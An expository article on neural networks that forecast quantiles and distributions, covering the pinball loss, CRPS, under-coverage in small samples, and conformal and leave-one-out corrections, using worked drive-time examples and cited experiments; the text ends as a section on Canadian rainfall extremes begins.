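# Neural networks that forecast quantiles and distributions, and their difficulties with small samples

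## Predicting quantiles with a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs fit past observations. Most networks that forecast a quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the level of a river, output a single number, called a point forecast. A point forecast doesn't show how far the outcome may differ from it, and decisions often depend on that information. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the examples of health authorities planning hospital capacity and power-system operators balancing supply and demand. Both need a probabilistic forecast, which describes the range of possible outcomes and their probabilities. A network can produce one by outputting either several quantiles or the parameters of a whole distribution.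 Both methods need data, which are scarcest at the ends of the distribution, where the most harmful outcomes usually lie.

Suppose a driver has a train to catch, and the time it takes to drive to the station varies with the weekday, the hour and the weather. The distribution of drive times on rainy Mondays at eight o'clock is the conditional distribution of drive time given those inputs. If half of these drives take 35 minutes or less and nine in ten take 50 minutes or less, then 35 minutes is the 0.5-quantile, or median, and 50 minutes is the 0.9-quantile. In general, for a quantile level τ between 0 and 1, the τ-quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability τ. A driver who accepts missing one train in ten should allow 50 minutes, and a point forecast of 36 minutes would be little help in finding that number.

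### The pinball loss

Nobody observes a quantile directly. Each rainy Monday yields one drive time, and one drive time does not show where the 0.9-quantile lies. Training therefore needs a loss function (a formula that turns a prediction and an outcome into a penalty) whose average is smallest when the prediction equals the quantile. The pinball loss has this property. For a guess q, an outcome y and a level τ, it is

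L(y, q) = τ · (y − q), when y ≥ q

L(y, q) = (1 − τ) · (q − y), when y < q

At level 0.9, each minute the drive runs over the guess adds 0.9 to the loss, and each minute it falls short adds 0.1. Guessing too low therefore adds nine times as much loss as guessing too high by the same amount, which pushes the best guess upwards. At level 0.5, both directions count equally and the loss is half the absolute error.

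Why the best guess lands exactly on the τ-quantile takes a short calculation, which Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, and *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) both carry out by differentiating the expected loss. Write F(q) for the probability that the outcome is at or below q, and raise the guess by a tiny amount h. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above the guess, and the loss falls by τh. With probability F(q) the outcome lies at or below the guess, and the loss rises by (1 − τ)h. The expected change per unit of h is

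(1 − τ) · F(q) − τ · (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

As long as F(q) is smaller than τ, this number is negative and a higher guess lowers the expected loss. Once F(q) exceeds τ, a higher guess raises it. The minimum lies where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. The argument assumes only that the distribution has a finite mean. It also holds separately for every combination of inputs, so a sufficiently flexible function that minimises the expected loss gives the right quantile for both rainy Mondays and dry Sundays.

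Training on real data only brings the expected loss near its minimum, so the forecast can still differ from the true quantile. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, derived bounds on this difference. A rough version follows from the calculation above. Differentiating F(q) − τ once more gives the probability density at q, so the expected loss curves sharply where outcomes are dense and is almost flat where they are rare, which makes extreme quantiles hard to estimate precisely. For a standard normal distribution, the density is about 0.40 at the median and 0.027 at the 0.99-quantile. The same small excess in expected loss therefore permits an error nearly four times as large at level 0.99 as at the median, whatever the number of observations.

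### Five observations

With a finite sample, the total pinball loss over the observations replaces the expected loss. Suppose the sample is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with no inputs, so that fitting a quantile means choosing one number. At level 0.9, the guess 4 lies above three observations, at distances 3, 2 and 1, which contribute 0.1 · 6 = 0.6 to the loss. It lies 6 below the largest observation, which adds 0.9 · 6 = 5.4, for a total of 6.0. The guess 10 lies above four observations, at distances 9, 8, 7 and 6, and equals the fifth, so its total loss is 0.1 · 30 = 3.0. No other guess has a lower total, so the fitted 0.9-quantile is the maximum of the sample.

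Total pinball loss for the sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 10:

| Level τ | Guess 3 | Guess 4 | Guess 7 | Guess 10 | Guess 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 7.75 | 6.0 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 7.95 | 6.0 | 3.15 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The maximum is also the best guess at levels 0.95 and 0.99. At level 0.8, every value from 4 to 10 gives the same total loss of 6.0. Koenker notes the convention of taking the smallest such value, here 4. But a training procedure that moves the guess step by step will stop where it first enters that range, near 4 if it starts from below and near 10 if it starts from above.

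Five observations contain no information to separate the quantile levels above 0.8. If the sample came from an exponential distribution with mean 4, for example, the true quantiles at levels 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 would be 9.2, 12.0 and 18.4, but the fitted value is 10 at all three levels.

Koenker gives the general rule for linear models. If a model with p coefficients minimises the total pinball loss over n observations, and N of them lie strictly below the fitted line, then τ must lie between N/n and (N + p)/n. For a single constant, p is 1, so if four of five observations lie below it, τ can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. By the same rule, a sample needs more than 100 observations before the fitted 0.99-quantile drops below the maximum. Extra coefficients widen the range of observations that may lie below the fit. With 50 observations and ten coefficients, a fitted 0.9-quantile may have anywhere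 from 35 to 45 observations strictly below it. Neural networks have far more adjustable weights, and although the rule does not carry over to them directly, extra weights also widen this range.

### Quantile heads and distributional heads

The last layer of a network determines what kind of forecast it produces. A quantile head is an output layer with one number for each level of a quantile grid, the finite set of levels that the forecaster chooses in advance. Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, used a grid of 19 levels, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. All the outputs draw on the same earlier layers, so a single network serves the whole grid. Its training loss is the joint loss, the pinball loss averaged over the K levels of the grid:

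joint loss = (1/K) · (pinball loss at level 1 + ... + pinball loss at level K)

Training minimises the average of this quantity over all training observations. Quantiles between the grid levels can be interpolated, but those below 0.05 or above 0.95 cannot, because they lie outside the grid. The choice of grid is a modelling decision that also affects the forecasts.

An unweighted average of the pinball losses mostly reflects the central levels, because their expected loss is larger than that of the outer levels even when every output is correct. For a standard normal outcome, the expected loss is about 0.40 at the median and 0.10 at level 0.95. Brettin and Zanna compensate by weighting each level in inverse proportion to its expected loss under a normal distribution.

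A distributional head outputs the parameters of a named distribution, from which every quantile can be computed. The simplest case is the Gaussian head, which outputs the mean μ and the logarithm of the variance σ². Taking the exponential of the second output guarantees a positive variance. The τ-quantile is then μ + σ · z(τ), where z(τ) is the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, about 1.28 at level 0.9 and 2.33 at level 0.99. If the network outputs a mean drive time of 36 minutes and a standard deviation of 10, the predicted 0.9-quantile is 48.8 minutes and the 0.99-quantile is 59.3.

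The usual training loss for a Gaussian head is the negative log-likelihood. It is small when the predicted distribution has a high density at the actual outcome:

½ · [log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²] + constant

The squared term is large when the outcome lies many standard deviations from the mean. The logarithm increases with σ, so a network cannot lower its loss just by predicting a very large spread every time.

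Fitting this distribution to the five observations gives a mean of 4 and a variance of 10. The implied quantiles at levels 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 are 8.1, 9.2 and 11.4, whereas the pinball loss gave 10 for all three. These differences come from the assumed bell shape rather than the data, and the same shape puts the 0.05-quantile at −1.2, which is impossible for a drive time or an amount of rain. Brettin and Zanna raise this objection for rainfall, and they extend it to more flexible distributions with extra parameters for skewness and tail weight, because those also assign probability to negative amounts. With few data, both a named distribution and a finite grid of quantile levels seem unsatisfactory. Besher and colleagues explain that, in general, a named distribution restricts the forecasts that a network can express, while a finite grid avoids this restriction but leaves the tails and the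 gaps between levels unspecified.

Likelihood is not the only loss available to a distributional head. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares a whole forecast distribution F with one outcome y:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 when y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Plotted against z, it jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y, as a perfect forecast's curve would. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the forecast's curve and this step, so lower values are better. It has the same units as the outcome, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error.

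The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels from 0 to 1, so a network that minimises the joint loss on a dense, evenly spaced grid of levels comes close to minimising the CRPS. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024) gives a version for a forecast of K equally likely values, which treats the k-th smallest value as the quantile at level (k − 0.5)/K and doubles the average pinball loss. If the forecast values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and the outcome is 5, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the pinball losses are 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5. Their average is 0.7, so the CRPS is 1.4.

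A forecaster can also train a distributional head on the CRPS, as Rasp and Lerch did with a Gaussian head in 2018 (cited in Tyralis and Papacharalampous). The choice between likelihood and CRPS matters most for outliers. Far from the predicted mean, the Gaussian log-likelihood penalty grows with the square of the error, while the CRPS grows only linearly, so an outlier in a small sample has less influence on a network trained with the CRPS.

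Most of these ideas are older than modern deep learning. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended the ordinary sample quantile to linear models by minimising what is now called the pinball loss. Regression by absolute error, which estimates the median, goes back to the eighteenth century, but Koenker knows of no earlier interest in regression at other quantile levels. In 1992 Halbert White proved that neural networks can estimate conditional quantiles consistently, meaning that the estimates approach the true values as observations accumulate. Nix and Weigend proposed the Gaussian head in 1994. James Taylor, in *A Quantile Regression Neural Network Approach to Estimating the Conditional Density* (2000), applied a quantile network to daily exchange rates and judged it a useful alternative to quantile estimates from GARCH models, a standard family of models for changing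 volatility. Alex Cannon published an implementation in the statistical language R in 2011 and applied it to rainfall. CRAN, R's public archive, still distributes his software as *Package 'qrnn'*.

### One training step

Training starts from random weights and repeats one small step many times. Each step draws a batch of training observations, say 32, and computes the network's outputs for their inputs. It then compares each output with the observed outcome and calculates the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if each output rose slightly. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule, converts those numbers into a gradient for every weight. Finally, the step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

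The gradient of the pinball loss with respect to an output q is −τ when the outcome lies above q and 1 − τ when it lies below q. (When the two are equal, any number between −τ and 1 − τ can be used, and software picks one.) The gradient depends on the sign of the error, not its size.

Suppose a quantile head with levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 outputs 28, 36 and 50 minutes for one morning, and the drive takes 41. The outcome is above the first two outputs, so their gradients are −0.1 and −0.5, and below the third, so its gradient is +0.1. (The joint loss divides each gradient by three.) The step raises the 0.1-quantile slightly, raises the median more, and lowers the 0.9-quantile slightly. A drive of 49 minutes would have produced the same step. A drive of 51 minutes, or of three hours, would have changed only the last gradient, from +0.1 to −0.9.

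Training settles where these pushes cancel. Averaged over many observations, the gradient at level τ is the share of outcomes below the output minus τ, the sample counterpart of F(q) − τ. At level 0.99, each observation below the output pushes it down with weight 0.01, and the rare observation above it pushes it up with weight 0.99. In a small training set, very few observations push the output up, and its final position depends on where those few happen to lie.

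The central quantiles are robust because they are insensitive to the size of errors. If the largest of the five observations were 1,000 instead of 10, the fitted median would stay at 3, while the mean would rise from 4 to 202. High quantiles are not robust in small samples: the fitted 0.9-quantile is the maximum, so it would also rise to 1,000.

### Overfitting, crossing and coverage

A low loss on the training data does not guarantee good forecasts, because a network with enough weights can overfit, fitting the noise in its training set and doing worse on new observations. In an extreme case, if no two training observations share the same inputs, a large enough network with a quantile head can make every predicted quantile equal the observed outcome for each training observation. The joint loss is then zero, and the predicted 0.1-quantile and 0.9-quantile for each training observation are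 the same number.

The standard precaution is to hold back part of the data as a validation set, which is never used to update the weights. After each pass through the training data, the forecaster computes the loss on the validation set, which usually falls at first and rises again once overfitting begins. Early stopping means ending the training around that point and keeping the weights with the lowest validation loss. This method leaves less data for training, which matters when the sample is already small, and it gives little guidance on extreme quantile levels. A validation set of 20 observations contains on average two outcomes above the true 0.9-quantile, and about four times in five it contains none above the true 0.99-quantile.

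Quantile crossing is a separate fault, in which the model predicts a lower value for a higher quantile level, for instance a 0.9-quantile of 52 minutes and a 0.95-quantile of 50. No distribution has such quantiles, since any outcome below 50 minutes is also below 52. Crossings arise easily, even with straight lines. If the fitted median drive time is 20 minutes plus 2 minutes per millimetre of rain, and the fitted 0.9-quantile is 30 minutes plus 1.5 minutes per millimetre, both are 60 minutes at 20 millimetres, and in heavier rain the median exceeds the 0.9-quantile. Tyralis and Papacharalampous trace the problem to fitting a separate model for each level, and they note that training jointly over several levels eases it. Joint training can still produce crossings, because its loss contains no term that compares the outputs with each other. Remedies include sorting the outputs and adding a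 penalty for crossings. A Gaussian head cannot produce crossings, since μ + σ · z(τ) always rises with τ.

One judges a forecast by comparing it with outcomes not used in training. Coverage is the share of these outcomes that fall at or below a predicted quantile, or inside a predicted interval. It should be about 90% for a 0.9-quantile, and also for the interval between the 0.05-quantile and the 0.95-quantile. Under-coverage means coverage below the stated level, as when a nominal 90% bound holds less than 90% of the time.

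A good forecast needs good coverage and also sharpness, which means that its distributions are concentrated and its intervals narrow. A forecaster who ignored the weekday and the weather and gave the same 0.9-quantile every morning could reach 90% coverage over a year, but that quantile would be too high on Sundays and too low on rainy Mondays. The usual aim, as Tyralis and Papacharalampous put it, is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping predicted probabilities in line with observed frequencies. The pinball loss and the CRPS each measure coverage and sharpness together in one number.

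Coverage can mislead, as in a comparison by Besher and colleagues, who tested forecasting models on the last 12 months of a monthly series of airline passenger numbers. Two models reached 100% coverage, but their intervals were so wide that they scored badly on a measure that combines width with misses. TimesFM-2.5, a pretrained model that outputs quantiles, had the best CRPS, and its intervals covered 91.67% of the outcomes, or 11 of the 12 months. In a test this short, one month more or less inside the intervals changes coverage by more than eight percentage points. Longer tests reduce this imprecision only slowly. Over 100 independent outcomes, the measured coverage of a perfectly correct 0.9-quantile still has a standard deviation of three percentage points.

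## Why a fitted 90% quantile covers less than 90% of new data

A quantile fitted to a finite sample differs from the true quantile by a random amount. When there are no inputs and the sample of n independent observations is large, the standard error of the fitted value (its standard deviation from one sample to the next) is approximately

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q)

where f(q) is the probability density at the true τ-quantile q. The numerator is the standard deviation of the share of observations that fall at or below q. Dividing by the density converts an error in this share into an error in the value. Where outcomes are sparse, the fitted value has to move a long way to pass one more observation.

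For a standard normal distribution and n = 100, the standard error of the estimated quantile is about 0.13 at the median, 0.17 at level 0.9, 0.21 at level 0.95 and 0.37 at level 0.99. A forecaster would need almost 900 observations to estimate the 0.99-quantile as precisely as 100 observations estimate the median. The value 0.37 is itself rough, because the formula is accurate only when many observations lie on both sides of the quantile, and on average only one in 100 lies above the 0.99-quantile.

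These errors go in both directions, but they lower the average coverage slightly. For any continuous distribution, a new outcome is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 gaps between and around n sorted observations, so the k-th smallest observation covers a share k/(n + 1) of new outcomes on average. With five observations, the fitted 0.9-quantile is the maximum, which covers 5/6 of new outcomes, or 83%. With 100 observations, the usual convention picks the 90th smallest, which covers 90/101, or 89.1%, so a modest sample almost removes the problem when the model has no inputs.

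### Errors in the coefficients

Inputs make the shortfall much larger. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, analysed a case that should favour quantile regression. Their outcomes follow a linear model,

y = w · x + z

in which x contains d independent standard normal inputs, w holds the true coefficients, and the noise z does not depend on x. The true τ-quantile is then w · x plus the τ-quantile of the noise, so a linear model with an intercept can represent it exactly. The forecaster estimates the coefficients and the intercept by minimising the pinball loss over n observations.

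Bai and colleagues let n and d grow together, so that the dimension ratio d/n (the number of inputs divided by the number of training observations) approaches a constant. For levels above 0.5 and a small ratio, they proved that

coverage ≈ τ − (τ − ½) · d/n

for any noise distribution with a smooth density. At level 0.9 with ten observations per input, the coverage is about 0.9 − 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.86. The bound that should miss one outcome in ten misses one in seven. The same result holds in mirror image for lower quantiles.

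This shortfall does not appear in older theory. The classical results keep d fixed while n grows, so d/n goes to zero and the shortfall disappears. The bounds of Steinwart and Christmann apply to finite samples, but they limit the size of the error without determining its direction.

To check the formula, Bai and colleagues simulated the model with 100 inputs and between 200 and 5,000 observations, at levels from 0.5 to 0.98. They generated eight random data sets for each combination and calculated the coverage of each fitted bound exactly, which they could do because they knew the noise distribution. At level 0.8, the formula was accurate for almost every ratio of inputs to observations up to 0.5. At levels 0.9 and 0.95, it was accurate only for small ratios, although the full equations it approximates matched the simulations throughout.

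The main cause is error in the coefficients, which makes the fitted bound too high for some inputs and too low for others. The effects on coverage do not cancel. In the earlier example, the forecast drive time is normally distributed with a mean of 36 minutes and a standard deviation of 10, so its 0.9-quantile is 48.8 minutes. A bound five minutes too high covers 96.3% of drives, a gain of 6.3 points, while one five minutes too low covers 78.3%, a loss of 11.7 points. If both errors are equally common, the average coverage is 87.3%. The loss is larger because the distribution function is concave above the median. Outcomes become rarer as drive time increases, so raising the bound adds fewer of them than lowering it by the same amount removes.

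Errors of this size are realistic. In the linear model, each coefficient has the same large-sample standard error as a quantile without inputs, and the squared errors of d coefficients add up. The bound for a randomly drawn input is therefore off by an amount with standard deviation

√(d/n) · √(τ(1 − τ)) / f(q)

For standard normal noise, a quantile level of 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, this is 0.54 standard deviations of the noise. Collecting more data does not reduce it if the number of inputs grows in proportion.

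The fitted intercept also has an error, whose direction depends on the noise. Normal noise makes the intercept too low, which worsens the shortfall, while other noise distributions push it up. For normal noise at level 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, expanding the formulas of Bai and colleagues shows that about 3.3 of the four missing points come from the coefficients and 0.7 from the intercept. When the two effects are added, the parts that depend on the shape of the noise cancel, so the total depends only on τ and d/n. A second theorem covers a broader class of data, in which the spread of the noise may vary with the inputs. It assumes that the inputs and the noise are symmetric, the noise has a single peak, the true quantile is linear with a known intercept, and the level is above 3/4. Under these conditions, any small error in the coefficients lowers coverage by at least a constant times the square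 of that error.

In the extreme case, a linear model has clearly more inputs than observations and can pass through every training outcome, which makes the pinball loss zero at every quantile level. Bai and colleagues showed that gradient descent then reaches the same fit whether the target is the 0.6-quantile or the 0.99-quantile. With symmetric noise, a new outcome is about equally likely to fall above or below this fit, so coverage is close to 0.5.

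### Six data sets and four models

The theorems above concern linear models, but neural networks usually have more weights than there are observations to train them on. Bai and colleagues therefore also trained networks on six public data sets: crime rates in US communities, bike-sharing demand, a Tennessee study of school achievement (STAR), and three panels of a US survey of medical spending (MEPS). They trained on 80% of each data set, measured coverage on the rest, and averaged over eight random splits and initialisations. They tested a linear model and two networks with two hidden layers, one with 64 units per layer and one with 512. They also tested another network with 512 units per layer, in which they trained only the last layer and left the inner layers at their random starting values.

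Coverage in percent on new data, for a nominal 90% upper bound:

| Data set | Inputs | Training observations | Linear | Width 64 | Width 512 | Width 512, inner layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community and Crimes | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| STAR | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Bike | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| MEPS 19 | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
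| MEPS 20 | 139 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
| MEPS 21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

On the crime data, the linear model's coverage falls 1.4 points short of 90%, while the formula gives a shortfall of 2.5 points. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is 1.5 points. The wide network covers only 63% of new outcomes. With 100 inputs, it has about 315,000 weights for 1,599 observations.

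Layer width alone does not explain this, because the frozen network is equally wide and covers 87.9%. It has only 513 trainable weights, and it is less flexible than even that number suggests, since the linear formula with 512 inputs would give a coverage of about 77%. One likely reason is that gradient descent hardly changes some combinations of weights in the time available, so the fit stays far from the minimum that the theorem assumes.

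A larger data set helps. On Bike, even the wide network covers 87.7% of new data. But the number of observations alone doesn't predict coverage well. The medical surveys have more observations than Bike and much lower coverage, perhaps because they have 139 inputs instead of 18.

Training at a level above 0.9 only partly corrects the shortfall from 90% coverage. On the crime data, a width-64 network covers 76.5% of new outcomes when trained at level 0.9 and 86.2% when trained at level 0.95. The wide network covers only 74.4% when trained at level 0.95.

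The linear formula can also overstate the problem on real data. Bai and colleagues reduced one of the medical surveys until d/n was 0.2, where the formula gives 82%, but the linear model covered 87.2%. When they replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones from a fitted linear model, it covered 87.0%, so a curved relationship in the real data does not explain the gap. Possible explanations are that the survey's inputs are not normally distributed and that training for a fixed number of steps may again have stopped before the minimum.

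All of these models trained for 1,500 passes through the data, so the comparison shows how far coverage can fall when a flexible network keeps training, but not how far it would fall with early stopping. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) partly answer that question in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. They trained width-64 networks on 11 data sets, including all six above, and chose the number of passes by cross-validation. Their two-sided 90% intervals covered 88.5% of new outcomes on average, before any correction.

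That is much better than most of the width-64 results in the table, but early stopping may not be the only reason. Romano and colleagues also used dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a different optimiser, and their average includes data sets with tens of thousands of observations. Neither group tested a change in the stopping rule alone. Romano and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the coverage of nominal 95% intervals from quantile networks ranged from 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings. Early stopping and averaging several networks can reduce errors in the fit, but neither guarantees any particular coverage.

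### Correcting the bound with held-out data

Conformal prediction does provide a guarantee. It measures the errors of a fitted model on observations that the model has not used and moves the forecast accordingly. Romano and colleagues applied this idea to quantile regression. For a single upper bound at level τ, the procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of m observations.
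2. Fit the τ-quantile on the training set only.
3. For each calibration observation, compute a score, the outcome minus the predicted bound. The score is positive if the outcome exceeded the bound.
4. Sort the scores, take the one with rank τ(m + 1), rounded up, and add it to every future bound.

Suppose a driver has held out 99 mornings and wants a 0.9 bound. The rank is 0.9 · 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is six minutes, every predicted bound rises by six minutes. If that score were negative, the bounds would fall, so the method also corrects forecasts that are too cautious.

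The proof uses the same counting argument as the case without inputs. If the calibration observations and the new observation are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores. The probability that it is no larger than the chosen score is therefore at least τ. If no two scores are equal, the coverage is also at most τ + 1/(m + 1). This argument holds however well the network fits, so even a badly overfitted network gets the right average coverage, though usually with wide intervals. The guarantee is lost if the observations aren't exchangeable, for example because a road closes after the calibration period.

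For two-sided intervals, the score is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, or a negative number if it falls inside, and the correction moves both ends by the same amount. In the experiments of Romano and colleagues, the correction raised the networks' average coverage from 88.5% to 90.05%. The average interval length fell from 1.49 to 1.40, although the corrected networks trained on half as many observations. Romano and colleagues suggest that the intervals became shorter because the correction narrows those that are too wide and because the corrected method also tuned the quantile levels by cross-validation. The guarantee applies to the interval as a whole, so outcomes may miss one end more often than the other. Correcting each end separately guarantees the coverage at each end, but it increased the average length to 1.58.

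Conformal calibration needs held-out data. If there are too few calibration observations, the required rank exceeds their number and no finite bound exists. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this by adding a score of infinity to the calibration sample. A finite 0.9 bound needs at least nine calibration observations, a 0.99 bound needs 99 and a 0.999 bound needs 999.

A calibration set just above the minimum size gives an unreliable correction. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but the coverage from any one set varies. At level 0.9, the standard deviation of this coverage is about four percentage points with 50 calibration observations and about one point with 1,000.

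Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, varied the share of the data used for fitting from 10% to 98% to find the best division. Small shares gave poor fitted quantiles and intervals that did not adapt well to the inputs, while shares close to 100% made the coverage erratic. They recommend using about 70% to 90% for fitting. Small data sets remain difficult even with a good division. On a data set of 1,030 concrete samples, the corrected 90% intervals covered 87.5% on average over ten random splits, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, part of which comes from the small test sets. On the larger of two Facebook comment data sets, with 81,311 observations, the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

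Intervals can have correct coverage and still be the wrong length. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (2025) derives a bound on the expected error in length for a permitted miss rate α. With a large calibration set, the bound is of order 1/√n + 1/(nα²), where n is the number of training observations. Reducing the permitted miss rate from 10% to 1% multiplies the second term by 100, so keeping the bound equally small requires far more training data.

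### Correcting the bound without held-out data

In a sample of 200 observations, giving up 50 for calibration is expensive. If the linear formula held exactly, no calibration would be necessary, because the forecaster could ask for a higher level from the start. Write κ for d/n and a for the adjusted level. Setting the coverage at level a equal to the target τ gives

a − (a − ½)κ = τ, so a = (τ − κ/2) / (1 − κ)

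For τ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, the adjusted level is 0.85/0.90 = 0.944. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, attribute an adjusted level to Bai and colleagues but print the denominator as 1 − κ/2, apparently a misprint. With that denominator, the adjusted level is 0.895, which is below the 0.9 target and would lower the coverage further, to about 0.855.

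The formula is only an approximation for linear models with small d/n. Gibbs and colleagues replace it with leave-one-out estimates, which require few assumptions about the data. They remove one observation, fit the bound to the others, check whether it covers the one removed, and repeat this for every observation. The share of observations covered this way is an estimate of coverage on new data, and the final fit still uses every observation.

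Computing the leave-one-out coverage directly would require n fits for every candidate level. Gibbs and colleagues showed how to get the same answer from one fit. Each observation has a dual variable, a number that measures its pull on the fitted bound. An observation above the bound pulls it up with strength τ, and one below pushes it down with strength 1 − τ, just as in a training step of a network. A linear fit without regularisation also passes exactly through about d + 1 observations, whose pulls take the intermediate values that balance the others. If one of these observations pulls upwards, the bound would drop below it when fitted without it, and it would count as a miss. If it pushes downwards, the bound would rise above it, and it would count as covered. The leave-one-out coverage is therefore the share of observations whose pull is downwards.

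This equality holds with probability one if the outcomes have a continuous distribution and the fit includes a little regularisation, or if the forecaster adds a little random noise to the inputs. The estimates were still accurate in experiments that ignored these conditions. The paper also proves that, for normally distributed inputs and d/n below about 0.64, the estimate converges to the true coverage as n and d grow.

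They use the idea in three methods:

- Level adjustment searches for the level at which the leave-one-out coverage equals the target.
- Additive adjustment fixes the intercept at a chosen constant, refits the coefficients, and searches for the constant that gives the target coverage.
- Fixed dual thresholding adds the new observation to the fit with a hypothetical outcome, and raises that outcome until its pull on the bound exceeds a threshold taken from the training data. It has to do this separately for every prediction.

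In the simulations, adjusting the level alone worked only up to a dimension ratio d/n of about 0.1. Beyond that, even a level just below 1 gave too little coverage. This is probably because a bound fitted at such a level lies on or above every training observation and touches about d + 1 of them, most of which would have exceeded the bound if it had been fitted without them. New outcomes therefore exceed the bound in roughly d/n of cases, which is more than 10% once d/n is above 0.1. By the same reasoning, raising the level alone can correct a 0.99 bound only when there are at least about 100 observations per input. Additive adjustment also failed at ratios of 0.3 and above, where the search almost always chose the largest constant allowed and coverage was still too low.

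Both methods work at higher ratios with ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared coefficients that limits how closely the bound can follow the training data. Several combinations of penalty and level can give the right leave-one-out coverage, and Gibbs and colleagues choose the one whose misses are least correlated with any input. They also tried keeping the level at 0.9 and increasing only the penalty, but this shrank the coefficients too much. Adjusting both gave smaller coefficient errors at every ratio.

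Their simulations use the same kind of linear model as Bai and colleagues. With 300 observations and no correction, a 0.9 bound had about the intended 10% miss rate with one input, a visibly higher rate with 15 or 30 inputs, and more than twice the intended rate with 90. The formula gives a 22% miss rate for 90 inputs. In a separate simulation with 200 observations, all three corrections kept the miss rate near 10% whatever the number of inputs. When they increased the observations and inputs together, keeping ten observations per input, the coverage of individual fits clustered more tightly around the target.

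Their real data were the crime data, with 400 training observations and up to 99 inputs, and a set of online news articles, with 200 training observations and up to 55 inputs. They built 90% intervals and averaged the results over 20 random splits of the data. Uncorrected quantile regression fell further below 90% coverage as they added inputs, while all the corrected methods reached about 90%, including conformal correction with a quarter of the data held out. Among these methods, level adjustment and additive adjustment gave the shortest intervals. Their earlier method, which relies on a random cutoff, gave intervals up to twice as long as level adjustment. Fixed dual thresholding gave wider intervals than the two adjustments, but its misses were less correlated with the inputs.

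All of these experiments used linear models. The one-fit shortcut requires a convex problem, meaning one without separate local minima, and training a network's inner layers is not convex. A forecaster could apply the shortcut to the last layer if the inner layers are frozen. For a network trained in full, conformal correction with held-out data is simpler.

### Average coverage and coverage at each input

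Conformal correction guarantees coverage only on average over all inputs. A corrected bound can still be too high on dry Sundays and too low on rainy Mondays, like the single bound for every morning in the earlier example.

In the linear example, with standard normal noise and a fitted bound whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.54, raising the bound by about 0.18 everywhere brings the average coverage back to 90%. But this constant shift doesn't correct the coefficients, so coverage still varies from point to point. It is about 98% where the original bound was 0.54 too high, and 82% where it was 0.54 too low.

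Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2024) used a neural network to demonstrate the problem in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*. They simulated 100 observations with a single input between 0 and 1. Near 0, observations were rare and the mean outcome oscillated rapidly, although outcomes varied little around it. Near 1, observations were plentiful but outcomes varied more around the mean. The researchers deliberately chose training settings that led to overfitting. Over 150 repetitions, the conformal intervals reached 90% coverage on average, but coverage was far below 90% near 0 and above 90% elsewhere.

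Scaling the correction by the width of the predicted interval did not solve this. The width reflects how much the outcomes vary, but the correction should be largest where the network's estimate is least reliable. In this simulation, the outcomes varied most at one end of the input range, and the estimate was least reliable at the other. Rossellini and colleagues instead scale the correction by how much the estimated quantiles differ between networks trained on resampled data, or between successive passes of a single training run. This brought coverage close to 90% across the whole input range, and the guarantee on average coverage still held.

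The method depends on a good estimate of the network's uncertainty, which is hard to obtain from a small sample. In addition, for continuous inputs, no method can guarantee coverage at every input without assumptions about the distribution, unless its intervals are too wide to be useful. Rossellini and colleagues therefore prove only average coverage, and present the even coverage across inputs in their simulation as an empirical result.

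## Rainfall extremes in Canada from short records

Engineers who choose the size of storm drains and culverts need to know how intense rain can become at a site. They usually use intensity–duration–frequency (IDF) curves, which show how a storm's intensity, in millimetres per hour, depends on its duration and rarity. To estimate these curves, hydrologists take the most intense five minutes, hour or day of rain in each year of a station's record. The T-year storm is the quantile of these yearly maxima at level 1 − 1/T, so the 10-year storm is the 0.9-quantile, the 20-year storm is the 0.95-quantile and the 100-year storm is the 0.99-quantile.

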